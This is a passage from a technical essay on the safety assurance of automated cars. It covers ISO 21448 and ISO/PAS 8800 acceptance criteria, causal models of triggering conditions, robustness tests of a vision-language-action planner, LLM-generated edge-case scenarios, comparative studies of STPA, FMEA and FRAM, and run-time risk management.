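- Minimum endogenous mortality compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

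Engineers then have to turn a criterion of this kind into a test plan. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) distinguishes the acceptance criterion, which sets an acceptable residual risk, from the validation target, which is the number of hours or miles of testing needed to show that the car meets the criterion. According to the paper, current criteria rely heavily on databases of fatal accidents and on recordings of ordinary driving. These sources describe how people crash, but a car with learned perception may crash in different situations.

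Burton and McDermid complained that the standard offers no guidance on setting quantitative criteria for whether few enough unknown triggering conditions remain. This complaint needs qualifying even for the 2019 edition, which they cited. ISO (2019) had a section on evaluating residual risk, and an annex with an example of how to define and validate an acceptable false-alarm rate for automatic emergency braking. The current 2022 edition defines an acceptance criterion and gives the example of one accident per so many kilometres, derived from traffic statistics.

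This only partly answers the complaint. Designers cannot tell from an accident rate how many triggering conditions are still unknown, which was Burton and McDermid's concern. Putze also thinks the binding part of the 2022 text is sparse compared with other standards. A manufacturer therefore must set and defend a criterion but has considerable freedom in choosing it.

### Conditions that depend on each other

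The simple sum treats conditions as independent, but many are not on real roads. For example, low sun often coincides with the morning rush, when more people are crossing the street.

A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram with a node for each condition and arrows from the conditions that influence it, and each node has a table of probabilities. Suppose a fifth of all driving hours fall in the rush. Glare is present in 4% of these hours and 0.25% of the others, which gives the same 1% overall as before. A pedestrian steps out in front of the car in 5% of rush hours and 0.5% of the others, or 1.4% overall. An engineer who treated glare and pedestrians as independent would expect both in 0.01 × 0.014 = 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ of hours. If rush hour is the only thing that links them, the network gives

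(0.2 × 0.04 × 0.05) + (0.8 × 0.0025 × 0.005) = 4.1 × 10⁻⁴,

about three times as many. Engineers can update the tables as the fleet collects data, and can estimate the risk for a particular time and place instead of an average hour.

Probabilities alone do not show which remedy will work. Suppose test records show that the car misses more pedestrians when the sun is low. Glare may be washing out the camera image. Or the glare may be harmless, and the misses may be due to delivery vans, which fill the streets at the same time of day and hide people from the sensors. Both explanations fit the records, and under either one an engineer could predict more misses in low sun on those same roads. But a lens hood would help only if glare is the cause.

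A structural causal model can express the difference. Each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and some random variation. To predict the effect of the hood, an engineer sets the glare on the lens to zero and leaves the other equations unchanged. The predicted number of misses falls if glare causes them but stays the same if vans do.

A causal link is also more likely than a correlation to hold in another city, where the vans might come at night. After a crash, investigators can use a causal model to ask whether the car would have braked if the sun had been higher and everything else about that morning had been the same. Engineers can rarely tell from recorded drives which causal model is right, but they can often find out by experiment, for instance by simulating the same street with and without glare.

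All these models contain only the variables someone put in them. More driving can improve the tables for glare and rush hour, but it won't add a node for the vans if nobody recorded them. The engineers are then in the same position as Gansch and Adee's astronomer with two planets.

### Learned perception

In 2024, ISO published a further document, ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence. Nolte and colleagues explain that it covers models that make inferences or predictions without being completely defined by human knowledge. It applies to a neural network that recognises pedestrians, for example, but not to a fixed set of hand-written rules.

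ISO/PAS 8800 extends the search for insufficiencies to the data and the training. Engineers have to ask, for example, whether the training images included enough people in front of a low sun. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, report that the document also requires developers to expose gaps in the data and the model by creating artificial edge cases, which are rare situations near the limits of the design domain. The document does not specify how to create them.

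ISO/PAS 8800 also presupposes that somebody has already analysed the safety of the whole vehicle. Nolte and colleagues object that it does not connect that analysis with the measured performance of the network. Suppose a network detects pedestrians in 99% of test images. Its score is the same whether the misses are single frames scattered through a drive, which may hardly affect how the car drives, or two consecutive seconds in which it fails to detect the same person, whom the car may then hit.

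ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of the whole automated driving system. It was still a draft when Burton and McDermid listed it among the relevant standards in January 2023.

### Driving without component boundaries

This works best when the car has separate components, because engineers can then test the perception software in glare, record what it gets wrong, and work out what the planner will do with an incorrect list of objects. ISO calls a component's wrong result an output insufficiency and traces its effect on the vehicle's behaviour.

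In end-to-end driving, one learned model turns camera images directly into a path for the car. It may not produce a list of objects to inspect. Engineers can still apply the formula to the whole vehicle by measuring how often it responds hazardously in glare. ISO's definitions allow this because an insufficiency can exist at the vehicle level.

Developers of end-to-end systems lose the ability to build a safety argument out of parts. If the car misses a pedestrian, they cannot easily tell whether it failed to see the person or saw the person and planned badly. Retraining to fix the problem may also change how the car responds to every other condition, so earlier measurements may no longer apply. Burton and McDermid restrict their proposals to machine learning for specific tasks and do not cover end-to-end systems, so this difficulty is not unique to ISO's approach.

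Vision-language-action models are a recent kind of learned driver that also produces text. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), a study by two NVIDIA researchers, tested a 10-billion-parameter model called Alpamayo R1. The model predicts a path from camera images and writes a short explanation, such as that it is slowing because the car ahead is braking. The researchers altered each of 1,996 recorded clips of real driving in eight ways: four levels of random noise in the images, two levels of fog, one darkening and one brightening. This gave 15,968 comparisons between an altered clip and the original. Nothing else in a clip changed, so any difference in the path came from the alteration. A causal model requires this kind of experiment.

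They defined the safe noise level as the highest at which the average error in the predicted path stayed within 15% of the error on clean images. For all clips together it was 50, on a scale tested up to 70. Broken down by manoeuvre, the results differed:

| Manoeuvre | Clips | Highest safe noise level | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving right around an obstacle | 7 | 30 | 30 to 70 |
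| Keeping in lane | 213 | 50 | 10 to 70 |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30 to 70 |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30 to 70 |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 50 to 70 |
| Stopping at a signal | 302 | 70 | 50 to 70 |
| Crossing an intersection | 344 | 70 | 50 to 70 |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that precision matters more than scene complexity. A traffic light stands out even in a noisy image, but to squeeze past a parked car, the model must locate the lane boundary to within centimetres. This is plausible, but the intervals overlap heavily and the strictest limit is based on seven clips.

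The second finding rests on more data. The model's explanation changed in 34% of the comparisons, and in these the path deviated by 21.8 metres on the researchers' aggregate measure, compared with 4.1 metres where the explanation stayed the same. Among the comparisons with a changed explanation, 11.8% of those at stop signals fell into the two most severe groups of deviations, compared with 2.9% of those in lane keeping. The model tolerated more noise at stop signals than in lane keeping, but when noise did change its explanation, severe deviations were more common at stop signals. A design domain with one noise limit for all driving would not reflect this difference.

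A changed explanation gives engineers something to inspect, but it is a crude substitute for the missing component boundary. The amount of wording that changed had almost no relation to how far the path moved (a correlation of −0.027). The researchers could also detect a change only by comparing against the clean clip, which a car on a foggy road does not have.

The study provides one factor in the formula, the model's response to a condition, and the model does not drive a car in the experiment. The study includes no collisions and does not show how often a real camera produces that much noise. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the work exploratory and note that automotive safety standards do not yet cover such planners.

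### Letting software look for trouble

People cannot write out every scenario in a large design domain by hand. One systematic approach is to combine the conditions in the domain with the behaviours the car must be able to perform. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) lists 21 such behaviours for motorways, cities and freight hubs. A lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap is one test, and varying the values gives a family of tests. The scheme makes omissions easier to see, but the paper presents it as an illustration, and the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test.

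Hodge and colleagues tried to make better use of the testing budget by having AI agents look for scenarios that cause failures. They tested a simulated robot in a round room. The robot had a seven-beam lidar and had already learned, over 15 million training scenarios, to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles.

The search ran on a laptop and used two language models. The first was given descriptions of the room, the robot and the safety requirements, and generated layouts of tiles and obstacles. The second critiqued the layouts, and the first revised them. The robot then attempted each layout 50 times. If it succeeded in 45 attempts or fewer, collided more than 24 times, or visited fewer than three-quarters of the tiles on average, the first model generated variations on that layout. Otherwise, the model generated a different kind of layout.

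The researchers compared 512 of these layouts with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot completed about four-fifths of its attempts in the random layouts. It completed a smaller share in the agents' layouts and collided more often. In one of the hardest, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, it collided 144 times in 50 attempts. The written descriptions helped the researchers group such cases and name a triggering condition, here the cluster near the start.

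It is less clear that the agents found subtle weaknesses. They usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit, while the random generators used anything from one tile upwards. Fuller rooms may explain some of the extra failures. A random generator that always used 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a better comparison. The agents also covered less of the room than the random generators did, and Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods together.

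Such a search is also limited by what it can vary. Everything in the room was stationary, and the agents could change only the position, size and number of predefined objects. They could find an unknown arrangement of obstacles, but not whether the robot fails in the dark, because they could not change the lighting.

### Conditions that interact

Burton and McDermid accept that designers can find obvious triggering conditions, such as poor light for a camera. Their doubts are about combinations.

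The formula shows why combinations of conditions matter. Suppose reflections from a wet road are present in 1% of hours, like the glare, and each condition alone makes the car miss a pedestrian in 1 of every 1,000 hours when it is present. Each then adds 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the conditions are independent, they occur together in 10⁻⁴ of hours. If the car misses a pedestrian in half of those hours, the combination adds 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than twice as much as the two conditions add separately. Tests of one condition at a time, like those on Alpamayo R1, would not reveal this added risk.

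A list of 100 conditions contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. The car's possible states multiply the number of cases, since a combination may be dangerous only at a certain speed or after the radar has dropped out.

Supporters of ISO's approach can reply that designers do not have to predict these combinations if they can discover them. A simulator can test thousands of pairs overnight, and most will prove harmless. Field monitoring covers far more driving than any test programme. A fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would encounter a condition that arises once in 100 million hours about every 100 days. Each discovery moves a scenario out of area 3 for the whole fleet, and the most frequent conditions tend to appear first.

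This reply works well for combinations of things that designers have already named, and for conditions common enough to recur. It is weaker elsewhere, because a monitoring team has to recognise a near miss as something new, and may never learn about it if the car did not record the relevant data. New vehicles and habits also add scenarios to area 3 while designers are removing old ones. Measuring how many remain is a separate problem.

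Burton and McDermid accept iteration, and recommend looking for unknown triggering conditions during operation and using the results to improve both the car and the argument for its safety. They disagree with ISO's approach over the first encounter with such a condition. Some car has to meet the condition before field monitoring can reveal it, and the software update that follows comes too late for the pedestrian in front of that car.

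## The case for analysing interactions instead of component faults

When a driver steers round a bend while waiting for the car to brake, and the software does not brake, the danger is hard to capture in a list of causes because it arises only from the combination. Nancy Leveson, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for more than twenty years that engineers should look for such accidents by studying how people and software control a system, instead of how its parts break.

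### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a set of constraints on what a system does. For example, the braking car must keep a safe distance from pedestrians. Software, drivers, manufacturers and regulators help to enforce these constraints, and an accident happens when their control is inadequate. Control can be inadequate because a component fails, such as a broken camera, but it can also be inadequate when every component works, and STAMP covers both cases.

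The model's basic unit is the control loop. A controller sends commands to a process and gets feedback about it, usually through sensors. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, an internal picture of the process that may be out of date or wrong. The braking computer's process model includes the objects ahead and an assumption about whether the driver is in control. The driver is a second controller of the same brakes, with beliefs about the road and about what the computer will do.

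A controller with a wrong process model can cause harm while working as designed. Harel (2026), in *STPD*, gives a military example from Kandahar in 2001, in which a GPS unit restarted in a different mode after a battery change and gave its own position instead of the target's.

### The steps of STPA

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is the hazard analysis that goes with the model. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, describe four steps:

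1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as the death of a pedestrian. They then name the hazards, the states of the system that could lead to a loss in bad circumstances, such as the car being too close to a pedestrian to stop.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers with their commands and feedback.
3. They take each command in turn and ask when it would be unsafe. The answers are called unsafe control actions.
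4. For each unsafe control action, they work out loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act that way and how a loss could follow.

The diagram in the second step shows functions, so analysts can draw it before anyone has chosen hardware such as a camera. Fischmeister and co-authors at the University of Waterloo used STPA to derive design requirements for automatic emergency braking.

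In the third step, analysts check each command against four types of unsafe control action. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA*, who work for the carmaker BYD, also use emergency braking to illustrate them. For the command to brake, the four types might give these entries:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Command not given | The computer does not order braking although a pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver is not braking |
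| Command given when it is unsafe | The computer orders hard braking on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind |
| Command given too early, too late or out of order | The computer orders braking too late for the car to stop before it reaches the pedestrian |
| Command stopped too soon or continued too long | The computer releases the brakes when the pedestrian drops out of the camera's view, before the car has stopped |

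Every entry includes a context, because whether braking hard is safe depends on the situation. None of the entries mentions a fault. A fault may appear in the fourth step as one possible explanation, alongside others in which nothing has broken.

### A missed command with no failure

To explain the first entry, analysts examine each part of the control loop for anything that could lead a fault-free computer not to apply the brakes.

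Analysts might start with the feedback and then examine the computer's process model. The camera and radar correctly report the pedestrian, and the steering sensor correctly reports that the driver is turning the wheel. The computer concludes from the steering signal that the driver is in control, but the signal is the same whether the driver is steering round the pedestrian or round the bend. The computer therefore withholds the brakes, as its specification requires.

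The analysts then do the same for the driver, who has seen the pedestrian and believes that the car will brake. The computer is deferring to the driver, but the driver can't tell this from the dashboard display, which looks the same when the computer is ready to brake.

The analysts can now write a new constraint, such as allowing the computer to treat steering as a sign of control only if the steered path would miss the pedestrian. They can also add feedback, such as a signal that tells the driver when the computer is holding back. Then they have to analyse the changed design. The car might now brake hard in the middle of a late swerve, and Zhong and colleagues list braking that makes the car unstable among the unsafe control actions for this system.

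A fault tree could represent the same collision by putting "driver is steering", "software defers to the driver" and "driver waits for the car" under an AND gate. Leveson's supporters would say that an engineer looking for failures is unlikely to write these events down, because none of them is a failure. That is a claim about what analysts do, so experiments can test it.

### Normal variation and gradual drift

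STAMP draws a good deal on the work of the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. *Architecture-Led Safety Process* (Feiler, Delange and colleagues, 2016) traces its layers of control to a Rasmussen model that Leveson adapted. The layers run from the operating process up through the organisations around it.

Rasmussen thought that a catalogue of errors and faults misses the pressures that shape behaviour. People look for ways to do their work with less cost and effort, and each change they make is usually sensible. Over time, the changes can move a system towards the boundary of safe operation, until some ordinary action takes it across. Suppose drivers find that automatic braking is reliable and begin to brake a little later themselves. The manufacturer gets complaints about needless braking, so its engineers make the software wait for more evidence before it brakes. Both groups are using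 up the same safety margin, though nobody has made a mistake on any particular day. Correcting the last person to act before a collision would achieve little, because the same pressures would act on the next person. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible and give people a chance to recover near it.

Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, built the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) around ordinary variation. Analysts first describe how work normally goes by listing the functions that people and machines perform. They describe each function by its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and available time. The output of one function may provide any of the other five aspects of another, and these links show which functions depend on each other. Analysts then examine how each output varies in normal use, for instance by being late or imprecise, and look for ways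 these variations could reinforce each other.

Suppose, for illustration, that the car's perception software takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to confirm a pedestrian, the planner takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and the brakes take 0.2 to 0.4 seconds to build up pressure. Every value is within specification, but the total ranges from 0.5 to 1.1 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car with the longest delay travels about 8 metres further before it brakes fully than one with the shortest. A late warning may also prompt the driver to steer, and the computer may then defer to the driver. In Hollnagel's terms, the functions have resonated, although none has failed.

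Adding up delays is routine engineering, but FRAM is more distinctive where functions adjust to one another, as the driver and the computer do here. It produces a map of dependencies, which does not give engineers a failure rate or a list of faults to fix.

### Early comparisons and the Stuttgart experiment

Early comparisons favoured STPA. In one, analysts applied it to the H-II Transfer Vehicle, a Japanese cargo spacecraft, and found all the causes of loss in the existing fault tree analysis as well as some new ones. In another, analysts studied a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, and derived 19 safety requirements that were missing from the two official safety documents. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes both and points out that the people making such comparisons had developed or helped to develop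 STPA. Besides, a second team that goes over a finished analysis will probably find something new whichever method it uses.

A controlled experiment avoids this problem by having people apply the methods separately. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, ran one at the University of Stuttgart with 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using fault trees for one, FMEA for another and STPA for the third. The techniques were rotated so that each was used on every system once. For each task, the students had two hours of training in the technique, then two hours to write safety requirements for the system's software.

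Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured how many requirements each technique yielded, as a share of all those reported for the same system, and how many types of requirement it covered. The averages were:

| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

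The differences in the share of requirements were statistically significant, as was the extra time for STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner therefore call STPA more effective but less efficient, but they define efficiency by time alone. Dividing the share of requirements by the time gives about 23% an hour for STPA, 21% for FMEA and 16% for fault trees, so the STPA groups worked for longer but not at a slower rate.

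These figures come from nine lists, one for each group and task. The students rated their own experience of safety analysis as low, and few had used any of the techniques before. The three shares used to measure effectiveness add up to exactly 100%. They would add up to more if two techniques had produced the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once in the total, so it seems that the researchers added the lists together without removing duplicates. A group could then score well by writing a long list, even if the other groups had found the same things. The classification of types came partly from Leveson's own scheme of control flaws, which may have favoured her technique. The researchers also did not measure whether a requirement was correct or important.

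The experiment is reasonable evidence that STPA leads beginners to write more software requirements. This is useful because component failure rates help least with software. The experiment does not show whether the extra requirements concern interactions that fault analysis would have missed.

### Two analyses of a braking system

Sulaman and colleagues addressed that question more directly by comparing individual hazards. Their system is similar to the running example, but it warns the driver first and brakes only if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher had already analysed it with STPA. A second, with long experience in industry, analysed it with FMEA from the same documents, without looking at the earlier results.

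The STPA analyst found 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst found 21. According to the article's text, 13 were common to both lists and 9 came only from STPA. However, its item-by-item comparison shows 11 STPA hazards with a match in FMEA and 11 without. The counts differ because two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two from FMEA. The FMEA analyst also found 8 hazards that the STPA analyst had missed, which brings the total to 30 distinct hazards.

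Both methods revealed hazards involving software, component failures and interactions. But among the hazards that only one analyst found, all those involving interactions between components came from STPA. The STPA analyst also gave more detailed causes, including late or missing messages. This agrees with what Leveson's supporters say, although the numbers are tiny.

Other details fit their account less well. Only the STPA analyst found that a false signal could make the car brake needlessly. Only the FMEA analyst found that the car might fail to return to manual braking and that an attacker might impersonate a sensor, even though Zhong and colleagues give FMEA a "no" for attention to cyberattacks in their table comparing the methods. FMEA in practice can be broader than its critics suppose. This analyst used a version adapted to software and listed a mistaken specification as one possible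 cause of trouble.

Neither analyst recorded any hazard involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that this may be because the system involves too little human input. But they also report that the system resets when the driver responds to the warning in time, and that a driver who adds brake pressure during automatic braking switches the collision avoidance off. A driver who responds but brakes too gently might then be left without help. The STPA analyst did examine the reset command, but listed only the hazard that it might not arrive, which would leave the car braking for no reason. Supporters of STPA would expect the method to reveal the danger of braking too gently as well.

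The overlap between the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed, using a method biologists use to count wild animals. The FMEA analyst found half of the 22 STPA hazards. If that analyst found half of all the hazards, the 19 on the FMEA list (counting the two split pairs once each) imply a total of about 38, of which about 8 are on neither list. The calculation assumes that every hazard was equally easy to find. Both analysts probably found the obvious ones, so the number they missed is likely to be higher.

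Only one person applied each method, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The STPA analyst had at most five years of experience in the field, while the FMEA analyst had about twenty in industry. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods gave similar results and complemented each other. The second conclusion may matter more to a manufacturer, because either analysis alone would have missed at least a quarter of the known hazards.

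### An expert's list at Continental

The comparisons so far set STPA against fault analysis. *Missing no Interaction* (Abdulkhaleq, Baumeister and colleagues, 2018) compares STPA with brainstorming by a safety expert, in a study at the car-parts maker Continental. The study covered the lane-change function of Cruising Chauffeur, an automated driving system for motorways. It focused on hazards that arise without malfunctions, for which the expert had already produced requirements.

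The STPA team identified 12 hazards and 14 unsafe control actions. One of these actions was requesting a lane change when the next lane had no gap, for instance because the system had wrongly determined that there was one. The analysis led to 41 safety requirements. The team could match only three of the expert's six lane-change requirements to anything in its own list.

One of the unmatched requirements was that the car must not change lanes while handing control back to the driver. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues class such a lane change as normal behaviour that becomes dangerous when two modes interact, the kind of case STPA is meant for. Another unmatched requirement was to watch for motorcycles riding between the lanes.

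Some of the matches were also loose. The expert wrote that the car must not block a corridor that other drivers have opened for emergency vehicles. The corresponding STPA requirement was that the system must not request a lane change when road and traffic conditions do not allow it. A programmer could satisfy that requirement without considering emergency vehicles, and Abdulkhaleq and colleagues acknowledge this danger.

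On the other hand, the STPA team had requirements that the expert lacked. Discussing one of them, that lane markings must be visible, led to a useful new rule that the car should not change lanes if it cannot detect the marking it is about to cross, because the line may be solid. The team had considered only two traffic situations, while the expert had typically imagined a different one for each requirement. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues suggest listing traffic situations before applying STPA. This seems sensible, but the analysis would then still depend on brainstorming.

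Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, applied four methods to automatic emergency braking. HAZOP is an older technique in which a team uses guide words to imagine departures from the intended design. Sun and colleagues used a theory of why people accept and use new technology to judge how applicable the methods are to automated vehicles. This approach can help a company choose a method that its engineers will adopt, but it does not test how many hazards the engineers would miss when using it. Sun and colleagues also discuss using the methods together.

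None of these studies measured accidents. The Stuttgart researchers counted software requirements, Sulaman and colleagues counted hazards, and the Continental team compared two lists of requirements. More requirements do not necessarily mean fewer collisions, especially if the important ones are hard to pick out. Diemert and Weber suggest following a system through its life and comparing the causes analysts predicted with the hazards that occurred, but they consider such studies difficult in practice.

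### Too many contexts

The third step of STPA has only four types of unsafe control action, but analysts must consider each type in many contexts, which create most of the work. Suppose they describe the situation by six yes-or-no facts: whether a pedestrian is ahead, whether the driver is braking, steering or accelerating, whether a lorry is close behind, and whether the road is wet. That gives 2⁶ = 64 contexts and, with four types, 256 questions about a single command. Ten more such facts raise the number of questions to 262,144.

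Harel argues that this growth makes an exhaustive analysis infeasible. Diemert and Weber had the same difficulty at the next step of the analysis, because there are "combinatorially many" loss scenarios. They recorded only one or two for each unsafe control action, to show that the method produces credible scenarios. Even for a simple water heater, they identified 8 unsafe control actions and 12 scenarios for one hazard. For an underwater robot, they identified 45 unsafe control actions and 60 scenarios for three hazards.

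Defenders of STPA reply that an analyst can stop tracing causes as soon as an effective safeguard is available, an argument reported by Sulaman and colleagues. If the car brakes whenever the steered path would hit the pedestrian, nobody has to list all the reasons why a driver might be steering. Someone doing an FMEA, by contrast, begins with every failure of every part, including many that could never hurt anyone. The argument is persuasive where a simple safeguard exists, but analysts still have to notice when the safeguard becomes unsafe in another context, as in the late swerve.

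Zhong and colleagues also reduce the work, using ratings to narrow the search for causes. They rate unsafe control actions by severity, controllability and exposure, as carmakers already do for hazards under ISO 26262. This fills a gap, because STPA itself has no step for ranking hazards. The exposure rating needs care, though, because it would be low for rare combinations of circumstances, which are one of the reasons for using STPA.

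### Different analysts, different diagrams

Every step of STPA after the second depends on the control structure, which two analysts may draw differently. One might draw the driver of the braking car as a controller with beliefs about the computer, while another might draw only an "override" signal entering the computer from outside. The second diagram leaves out the driver's beliefs, so the analyst using it may never find the collision on the bend.

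Diemert and Weber acknowledge this variability and try to reduce it with a reference diagram, a fixed sequence for building it up, and a list of causes that every analyst must consider. Following the sequence helped them organise their thinking and often led them to return to the source documents, but they did not test whether different analysts would reach similar results. Fault analysis has a similar weakness because someone has to decide which failures to list. The braking study used only one analyst for each method, so it cannot show which method depends more on its user.

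### Extensions to adaptive systems and shared control

Diemert and Weber developed these aids for self-adaptive systems, in which a managing part changes a managed part that does the main task. Earlier hazard analyses of such systems mostly looked at the managed part and assumed that the managing part would make its changes correctly. This assumption is risky because the managing part is usually complicated software too.

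They classify adaptations by how much engineers can establish in advance. Suppose a managing system adjusts the braking car when rain reduces what the camera can see:

- In Type 0, it changes something unrelated to safety, such as the colour of the display. Analysts mainly check that it does not interfere by accident, for example by using up processor time.
- In Type I, it chooses from settings that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions. Analysts ask how it might apply a setting from outside that set.
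- In Type II, each setting is safe only under stated conditions. Analysts also ask how the managing system might misjudge the conditions, or learn of a change too late.
- In Type III, it may create new settings while the car is running, and has to assess them there and then. Analysts must also consider whether it could be too slow to fall back on a safe setting, or have goals that conflict.

A scenario involving an underwater robot shows why the managing system needs analysis. When a sensor slows down, the managing system detects the change and searches for a new combination of sensor settings and speed. Because its stored model of how speed affects accuracy is wrong, it chooses too high a speed. The robot accelerates as instructed, and the measurements become inaccurate. An analyst who looked only at the sensor would have found the slowdown but missed the managing system's harmful response.

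Diemert and Weber tried the method on the robot, the water heater and a network of wireless sensors, which shows that analysts can apply it to different systems. They argue that it should be at least as effective as ordinary STPA because it keeps all the original steps, but they leave open whether it finds more.

Shared control between driver and vehicle needs a similar extension, because a driver's process model is harder to inspect than a computer's. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues describe one by Megan France, whose 2017 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives guidance on finding scenarios that involve people and machines. She tried it on an automated parking system. In the example of the bend, an analyst using this approach would ask why the driver expects the car to brake and how the driver could discover in time that it will not.

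The Continental team considered interactions with more than just the driver, and sorted them by who takes part. An automated car may have to interact with its own driver, other drivers, pedestrians, cyclists and the road environment. For example, a car that changes lanes without indicating has failed to interact with the driver coming up behind, even if its sensors measured the gap correctly.

### Joining control analysis to error propagation

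Engineers who adopt STPA can still trace faults. Feiler and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, combine the two. They begin as STPA does, with accidents and hazards of the whole system, and treat the system in its surroundings as a control loop. They then work down through the design and attach an error model to each component, which records the errors it can produce and pass on. Software can generate a table of hazards from the annotated design.

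One example is the computer that controls the fuel flow of an aircraft engine. A fault in the fuel valve can contribute to a loss of thrust, which contributes to a hazard for the aircraft. A temperature sensor stuck at zero may be harmless or serious, depending on how the rest of the system uses the reading. Analysts can use standard guide words for errors, covering values, timing and missing services, to describe what might pass between components.

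The combination suits a car in which parts break and controllers also misunderstand each other, but the misunderstandings are still hard to find. On the bend, the steering signal has the right value and arrives on time, so a search for wrong or late signals would miss the error. Analysts would have to define the error as a false belief that the driver is in control, and they would probably not think of that without STPA. Feiler and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the aircraft safety industry had not yet extensively evaluated either STPA or their combined method.

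### The edge of the diagram

Burton and McDermid think STPA is limited too, because it can only find problems within the model it starts from. Examining commands instead of failures widens the search, but only among the controllers, commands and surroundings included in that model. Neither of the Continental team's two traffic situations included a motorcycle between the lanes, and the analysis produced no requirement about one.

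Analysts can add the motorcycle once someone mentions it, and they can repeat the analysis as the car changes, but they cannot include an interaction that nobody has yet imagined.

Harel concludes that some of the safety work has to move from design time to the running system. He accepts that STPA improved on the older view of safety as reliability, but objects that it still assumes designers can largely identify the hazardous scenarios beforehand. In his proposed extension, designers define a limited number of operating scenarios, each with its permitted actions, and the system keeps checking that all its components are following the same scenario. On the bend, the driver and the computer are each acting as if the other is in charge. If the system could detect this mismatch, it would suspend normal operation until the two agreed. If it could not match the situation to any scenario, it would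 allow only cautious actions.

This would replace a long list of dangerous situations with a shorter list of acceptable ones. It would also add complexity, as Harel admits, because the checks and the recovery from a mismatch are themselves interactions that can go wrong. The computer on the bend would also need some evidence of what the driver is thinking, which a hand on the steering wheel does not provide.

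## The case for designing systems to withstand unforeseen conditions

If designers can't list every dangerous situation before release, they can build a machine that keeps assessing its own risk and becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Harel's run-time check is one version of this approach. Burton and McDermid argue for the broader idea and extend it to the companies and regulators around the machine.

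### The argument and its rivals

Their argument has four premises:

1. Open surroundings and unpredictable interactions leave some triggering conditions unknown when a system goes into service.
2. No model that engineers build beforehand contains all of these conditions.
3. Robustness protects a system only against what the model contains.
4. The conditions outside the model carry more risk than people should accept.

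They conclude that such systems must also be resilient. This assumes that resilience can reduce the remaining risk.

Each rival view conflicts most naturally with a different premise. Supporters of ISO 21448 can accept the first three premises and reject the fourth, because they expect designers to show that the remaining conditions are rare enough. Leveson's followers would question the second premise. They think many conditions look unforeseeable only because analysts searched for broken parts, and that a good control diagram would have included the driver who waits on the bend.

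A defender of component fault models can challenge the third premise with Powell's arbitrary failure model, which protects a system against failures that nobody has described. This is a counterexample, but it covers only the behaviour of failed parts. The defender could also make the first premise inapplicable by keeping the machine in surroundings that its makers can describe, such as a fenced track.

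The disagreement with ISO is therefore mainly about how much risk is left. Burton and McDermid reply that any argument that unknown conditions are rare is very uncertain, and becomes more so as systems grow more complex. But if nobody can measure the remaining risk, nobody can show that it is too high either. Their position is stronger if the burden of proof falls on whoever puts the car on the road, as it usually does in safety engineering.

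### One system that watches another

Their main technical proposal is a self-adaptive system. In the braking car, the managed system is the software that senses, plans and brakes. The managing system monitors that software and the surroundings, estimates the current risk, and intervenes to keep it tolerable. For example, it might lower the car's top speed when the camera image loses contrast.

*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes dynamic risk management as a repeating cycle of monitoring, analysis, planning and action. The analysis assesses both the danger in the surroundings and what the system can currently do about it. Both assessments are necessary because losing a radar may hardly matter on an empty road but be serious outside a school.

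There are two ways to decide how the system should adapt. *The Complexity Challenge* (2022), a Fraunhofer essay by the safety researcher Mario Trapp, calls the first planned adaptation, in which engineers work out the permitted configurations and the switching rules in advance. They can verify every configuration before release, but there may be a great many. Ten components with three settings each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and the car has to switch between them in the right order while moving.

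Alternatively, the system can do the analysis itself at run time. It then has to find only one acceptable configuration for the present situation, and it can use current measurements instead of worst-case assumptions. However, it may choose a configuration that nobody has checked. Trapp expects such systems to stay within a space of configurations that engineers have defined, and Burton and McDermid exclude machines that change their own goals.

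### Estimating risk on the move

A car passing a parked van illustrates the value of a run-time estimate. Suppose someone may step out from behind the van when the car is 12 metres away. If the brakes take half a second to respond and then decelerate the car at 8 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 19 metres to stop and would hit the person at about 38 km/h. A car that always assumes someone will step out must therefore pass every parked van at no more than about 37 km/h.

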